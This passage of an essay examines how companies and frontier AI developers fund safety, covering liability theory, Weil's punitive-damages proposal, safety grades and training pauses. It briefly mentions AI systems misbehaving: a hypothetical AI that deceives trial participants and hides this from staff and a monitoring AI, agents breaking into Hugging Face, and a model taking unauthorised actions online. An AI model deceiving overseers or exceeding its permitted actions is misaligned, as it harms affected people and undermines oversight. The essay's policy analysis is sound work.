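Respondents to several surveys expect larger budgets. In one by OneTrust, which sells governance software, 98% of 1,250 IT leaders expected their governance budgets to rise, by an average of 24%, CIO Dive reports. At that rate, a $100,000 budget would take more than six years to reach the $375,000 that a typical privacy programme had in 2024.

### How close is AI to the older fields?

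The fairest comparison is between companies of similar size. These figures are for organisations with revenue of roughly $10 billion or more:

| Type of spending | Revenue of organisations | Typical yearly budget or planned investment |
|---|---|---|
| Security, 2026 IANS survey | More than $10 billion | Over $30 million (average) |
| Responsible AI, Stanford HAI | $10 billion to $30 billion | $5 million to $10 million (median) |
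| Privacy, IAPP | $9 billion to $19.9 billion | $2.4 million (average) |

On these figures, large companies spend much less on responsible AI than on security, but more than on privacy. The comparison with security is fairly reliable, because security spending is also higher in Gartner's market figures and as a share of revenue. The comparison with privacy is much less reliable, because IAPP's own survey found that most AI governance budgets were smaller than the typical privacy budget, and McKinsey asked organisations what they expected to invest, which may differ from what they spend in a year.

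The categories also overlap, so adding the three budgets together would count some purchases more than once.

Spending on car safety is even harder to compare, because carmakers build much of the cost into each vehicle. The cost of a stronger fuel tank doesn't appear in a safety department's budget, just as an AI developer's spending on safety training doesn't appear in the budget of a company that uses its model.

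Equal budgets also would not show that a company takes as much care over safety as over security and privacy. IBM (2026) reports that organisations with controls built into their AI systems deploy 16 times as many agents as those relying on manual governance, and use a smaller share of their AI budget. IBM sells such controls, but the point is reasonable. A rule that blocks any refund above NZ$200 may cost almost nothing and protect the retailer better than an employee who approves 500 refunds a day without reading them.

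Nobody can yet say whether companies that use AI spend too little on safety for the harm they might cause, because the available surveys don't measure the expected loss or how well each precaution works. A company could start by recording how often each AI system makes a serious mistake, what those mistakes cost everyone affected, and how many hours employees spend preventing them.

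## Does financial risk make frontier developers spend in line with the harm they could cause?

A retailer can usually afford to compensate shoppers misled by its chatbot, but the developers of frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time, may not be able to pay for the worst harm their models could do. If a model helped terrorists build a biological weapon, the damage could easily exceed its developer's total assets.

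### Harm that a developer can't pay for

Suppose a developer has assets worth A and its model could do harm worth H. The developer can never pay more than it has. If it considers only its own costs, it chooses the safety budget x that minimises

x + p(x) · min(A, H)

where min(A, H) is the smaller of A and H. Any harm beyond A has no effect on the budget. Steven Shavell named this the judgment-proof problem in a 1986 article. Anthropic had about $131 billion in hand in October 2026, so it could pay for only about 13% of a $1 trillion disaster. A budget based purely on the company's own costs would ignore the other 87%.

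Gordon and Loeb's curve gives a rough estimate of how this affects spending. Suppose the disaster has a 1% chance each year with no precautions, and the first $10 million of safety work halves that chance. A developer that had to pay the full $1 trillion would spend $306 million a year and reduce the chance to about one in 3,200. With only $131 billion to lose, it would spend $104 million, about a third as much, and the chance would be about one in 1,100, nearly three times as high.

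Shavell also showed that negligence can work better than strict liability when a company can't pay in full. Suppose courts regard $306 million a year as reasonable care. A developer that spends that much owes nothing after an accident, while one that spends less could lose all its assets. Any developer with at least $250 billion would then choose to spend the $306 million. Under strict liability, it would spend that much only if it had the whole $1 trillion. But negligence has this advantage only if courts know what reasonable care is, and nobody can yet say how much work makes a frontier model safe.

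### What the owners could lose

Cash understates what a developer's owners have at stake. Anthropic's stock-market listing in November raised $81 billion, according to Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, which could bring its cash to about $212 billion. The company as a whole was worth $1.3 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, as Bhuiyan (2026) reports in *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*. (Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*, gives more than $2 trillion for that morning. The share price fell by only about 13% during the day, so the two figures must count the shares differently.)

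A disaster that destroyed Anthropic would cost its shareholders more than $1 trillion. The judgment-proof problem therefore barely applies to harm of that size, but it does apply to much larger harm. In 2020 the economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated that COVID-19 would cost the United States more than $16 trillion. If one of Anthropic's models helped someone start an equally costly pandemic, its shareholders' losses would equal about 8% of that cost.

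A developer's high market value would also do little to compensate victims of a disaster. Most of that value comes from expected future profits, which the disaster would wipe out, so victims would have to collect from whatever cash remained. They would share it with other creditors, as Takata's victims did. For Anthropic, those creditors could include its computing suppliers, to which Mowshowitz estimates it has committed roughly $800 billion.

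A developer has least to lose when it is already doing badly. For example, a developer might be worth $20 billion and falling behind. Suppose a rushed release has a 10% chance of making it worth $500 billion and a 5% chance of causing $1 trillion of harm. Its owners can lose only their $20 billion, so on average the release would gain them about $47 billion and cost everyone else about $49 billion.

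### The rival next door

Even a successful developer may worry more about a competitor's next model than about a lawsuit. Suppose a developer worth $1.3 trillion could delay a model by six weeks for extra safety work. The work would cut the chance of a $16 trillion disaster by 0.1 percentage points, which is worth $16 billion to the public but only $1.3 billion to the shareholders. The delay would also add one percentage point to the chance that a rival permanently takes the lead and halves the developer's value. That added risk costs the shareholders $6.5 billion, which is more than they gain from the safety work, so they would prefer not to delay.

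Much of that $6.5 billion would move to the rival's shareholders. If all the leading developers delayed together, none would fall behind and most of the cost would disappear. Over 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed an open letter asking the US government to help make a joint delay possible, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter.

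Without such an agreement, developers have become less willing to promise to pause. The *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous. Some made their pledges depend on what competitors do. In Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic told investors that it would lose to its rivals unless it could use its models to build better ones.

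Liability law barely covers the harm that developers cause by speeding up the AI race. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) imagines that Meta publishes a model that helps Chinese developers catch up. In this scenario, OpenAI feels pressure to hurry, takes less care and releases a system that injures people. No court would hold Meta liable for those injuries, although its decision made them more likely.

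### Charging for near misses

Some disasters would put an end to lawsuits altogether. Nobody can sue after human extinction, and a smaller catastrophe could still leave no working courts. (The developer's leaders would die in an extinction too, which is a good reason for them to be careful, but liability adds nothing to it.)

Weil therefore wants courts to make developers pay earlier, for small accidents that could have been much worse. In one example, an AI system runs a clinical trial of a risky drug. It can't recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and pressures others into joining, and it hides this from the staff and from a second AI system that monitors it. The drug seriously harms 100 participants, who each lose $100,000, so ordinary damages would be $10 million.

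The accident also shows that the developer released a system willing to deceive its overseers. Suppose the court finds that releasing it carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm was then $2 billion, which the court would add as punitive damages. Each participant would receive $20.1 million.

This award covers the whole risk only if the release was certain to lead to a case like this one. If such a release ends in a successful lawsuit one time in ten, the developer expects to pay only $200 million, and the court would have to award $20 billion to raise the expected payment to $2 billion. Anthropic could pay that, but many smaller developers could not, so the judgment-proof problem would return for them.

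Weil's plan would need big changes to American law. In an earlier summary of the proposal, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil notes that courts award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct and have no precedent for basing them on harm that never happened. The Supreme Court also said in 2003 that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional, and the clinical-trial example needs an award 200 times the compensation. Neither state courts nor legislatures could override a constitutional limit. Weil thinks state courts have the power to change the rules on punitive damages, but that legislatures are more likely to do it.

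A jury also might not be able to tell a 0.2% chance of catastrophe from a 0.02% one, a difference that would cut the award from $2 billion to $200 million. Weil replies that every safety policy depends on some estimate of the risk, and that a jury would know more than a regulator because it would have seen how the system failed. That is a fair point, but a regulator can require a sensible test without estimating the probability of catastrophe, while a jury's estimate would determine the size of the award.

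The developer's own risk assessment would often be the best evidence for that number. A developer that had written down "0.2%" would have given the victims' lawyers evidence for a $2 billion claim. Weil's proposal could therefore discourage developers from studying their risks, as the verdict against General Motors may have discouraged carmakers.

Weil concedes that the plan works badly if small accidents rarely come before large ones. A developer might also eliminate the small accidents without making a catastrophe less likely, for instance by training its model to behave well in clinical trials and nowhere else. Weil would therefore allow punitive damages only to the extent that the best precautions against the small accident would also have reduced the larger risk. The jury would then have another difficult estimate to make.

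The break-in at Hugging Face would be a good test case for Weil's version of damages. Ordinary damages would cover only the apparently modest harm that OpenAI's agents did there, while Weil's version would also make OpenAI pay for the harm that similar agents might have done to a hospital or a bank.

Weil wrote the 2024 article in reply to Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who see liability mainly as a way to fill gaps until governments regulate frontier AI. They worry that strict liability could hold back innovation. Weil answers that it would discourage only projects whose risks exceed their benefits, and that governments can subsidise benefits that developers don't capture. Weil also argues that regulators can require known safety practices but can't easily make companies look for better ones. This limit matters a great deal if known practices aren't enough,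 and Weil believes nobody yet knows how to make very capable AI reliably safe.

Even Weil doesn't expect liability to be enough on its own. It can't make a company able to withstand a foreign government's hackers, and foreign developers may ignore American judgments. Weil would also require developers to carry more insurance as their models' dangerous abilities grow, since some leaders will underrate the risk whatever the law says.

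Part of the plan could begin without punitive damages. Weil helped design a Rhode Island bill under which a developer would be liable if its AI did something that would be wrongful for a person to do, as long as neither the user nor any company that had modified the model intended or could have foreseen it. Victims would no longer have to name a precaution the developer should have taken, but the developer would still pay only for harm that actually happened.

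### What developers spend on safety

None of the leading developers appears to publish its safety budget or the share of its computing power that goes to safety. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the company has always devoted a "substantial fraction" of its efforts to AI's risks, but he gives no figure, and the phrase could mean 5% or 40%.

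In July 2023, OpenAI promised a new safety team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to work out how to control AI much smarter than people. The promise didn't cover computing power OpenAI obtained later, so if the company's total grew tenfold, the pledge would equal only 2% of it.

The team apparently never got the computing power it was promised. Jan Leike, one of its two leaders, resigned in May 2024 and said that the team had struggled to get computing power. OpenAI disbanded the team the same month. Fortune then reported, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests and had never come close to providing 20%. OpenAI lost some respected researchers over this, but it paid no fine or damages for breaking its promise.

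Outsiders have tried to estimate how much safety work the companies do from what they publish. Finke (2026), in *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, collected 86 posts from Anthropic's website, 59 from OpenAI's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's. An AI model classified each item by its title as safety, making AI more capable, or something else. Finke found that the safety share was rising at OpenAI, rising slightly at Google DeepMind and clearly falling at Anthropic.

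Anthropic's fall may not be real, because the count missed many of its safety posts, which appear only on a separate website. A reader of Finke's article pointed this out, and Finke agreed that the count needed a second version. The method also gives a short blog post the same weight as a year of work by 20 people. Developers keep most of their research on more capable models secret but readily publish safety work, so safety probably makes up a larger share of their published research than of all their research.

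Counting safety staff avoids some of these problems. In March 2026, Olson roughly estimated in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that everyone working on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight, which suggests a few hundred people. But headcounts leave out computing power, which can cost an AI company more than its staff. They also depend on who counts as safety staff, since an engineer who trains a model to refuse dangerous requests might belong to a product team.

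The Future of Life Institute grades what companies do instead of what they spend. Seven outside experts assessed nine companies on 37 measures, using evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026. The six areas they graded include "current harms" (problems such as unsafe answers, poor privacy and past incidents) and "existential safety" (preparation for disasters that could threaten humanity).

| Company | Overall | Current harms | Existential safety |
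|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | D− | F |
| Z.ai | D− | C− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | C− | F |
| xAI | F | F | F |
| DeepSeek | F | D− | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F |

No company did better on existential safety than on current harms, and seven of the nine did worse. This could be because companies put more effort into harms that someone could sue them for, but it could also be because preventing a catastrophe is harder or because the experts graded it more strictly. A company with a large safety budget could still get a D on existential safety because nobody has solved the problem.

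### Delay as a safety expense

Delay may be the most expensive precaution a developer takes. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in August. Anthropic then revealed that it had paused some of its own for several weeks, partly because its Claude Mythos 5 model had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during a British government test. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams stopped developing new features. Each reassigned team had to meet certain security goals before returning to its old work.

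On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve the model's security and behaviour, although no accident had forced it to. It said it might wait longer if it was not satisfied by January. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company was also moving more than 100 people, including several senior leaders, from building models to safety and security.

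A rough calculation suggests that the delay could cost far more than the transfers. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was about $1.3 billion a week. If the new model would have raised that by 10%, a six-week delay would lose about $780 million in sales. Moving 100 people who each cost $1 million a year would take $100 million of work away from other projects. Measuring Anthropic's safety spending by its staff would therefore miss most of the cost. The delay could cost much less than this estimate, because Anthropic can use the idle computers for something else, or much more if a rival gets ahead.

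Investors did not seem to mind the announcement. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market next opened, or about $90 billion for a company worth $1.3 trillion. Investors may have decided that a more careful company was a better investment. But Nolan also mentions rumours that weekend of a breakthrough by Anthropic in defeating encryption, which could have pushed the shares up too, and one morning's trading isn't enough to separate the two effects.

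Anthropic will start with a 14-day delay, which is also short compared with what Amodei wants the law to require. He proposes that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before they use a much more powerful model to help build the next one. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit that works on AI standards, told Nolan in September that pauses were a good first step but that companies needed to use the time to put serious preventive controls in place.

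Some of the companies' staff think the danger is greater than this response suggests. On 24 November, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Unhappy employees may be more willing than others to talk to reporters, so the report doesn't show what most staff think. But employees can see test results that outsiders can't. Anthropic's delay six days later applies to training a new model and doesn't settle what to do with the powerful models the company already has.

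### Is it the lawyers?

Fear of damages does not appear to be the main reason for safety work. If it were, the richest developers should do the most, because they can pay the largest awards. But the experts graded Google's parent company and Meta lower than Anthropic, though both make much larger profits. The timing of OpenAI's pause in training doesn't point to lawsuits either, since it came about three months before California sued over the break-in. OpenAI's lawyers could surely foresee a lawsuit, but the company had other reasons to act.

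One risk to OpenAI was that its researchers might leave. Andrew Freedman, co-founder of the nonprofit Fathom, argued that the company would have lost even more of them without a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Its head of safety systems and its head of ethics had already left. Losing a leading researcher affects a developer immediately, and staff can object to risks that would never end up in court.

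Amodei thinks competition for staff spreads good practice between companies. He asks candidates who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. He says customers sometimes have a similar effect. He has an obvious interest in saying that his company improves the others, and he doesn't count the practices they adopted. Staff pressure could weaken now that employees' wealth depends on the share price, or it could grow because employees who have become rich can afford to resign.

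Customers probably give developers reasons both to spend more on safety and to spend less. They want a model that won't leak their data, but they may switch to a rival whose model is more capable.

Regulators can act much faster than courts. According to the Future of Life Institute, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 model in June 2026, within days of its public release, citing national security. A developer loses sales as soon as such an order takes effect, and nobody has to prove that the model harmed anyone. That risk gives developers a good reason to spend on security in particular. It may also explain some of Anthropic's delay, though Amodei says the aim was to hold the company to a higher standard of safety.

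Some decisions are hard to explain without considering the beliefs of a company's leaders. Anthropic gave up a Pentagon contract because it would not allow unrestricted use of its model, citing concerns about autonomous weapons and surveillance of Americans. Expected lawsuits don't seem large enough to explain this decision. Anthropic's legal structure allows such choices. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and the public benefit it exists to provide. Its seven founders control just over half the votes on most shareholder matters through a special share that pays them nothing.

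That structure lets the founders spend more on safety than other shareholders would like, but it doesn't require them to. They also own ordinary shares, and they believe Anthropic can do more good if it stays among the leaders. Someone who believes that can sincerely decide that a long pause would make the world less safe, so it is hard to tell whether a decision was based on the mission or on competition.

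Some evidence may come in January. If a rival releases a much stronger model before then and Anthropic still isn't satisfied with its own, Anthropic could lose customers and part of its lead by delaying longer. Liability would give it little reason to accept those losses, since a model it hasn't trained hasn't harmed anyone.
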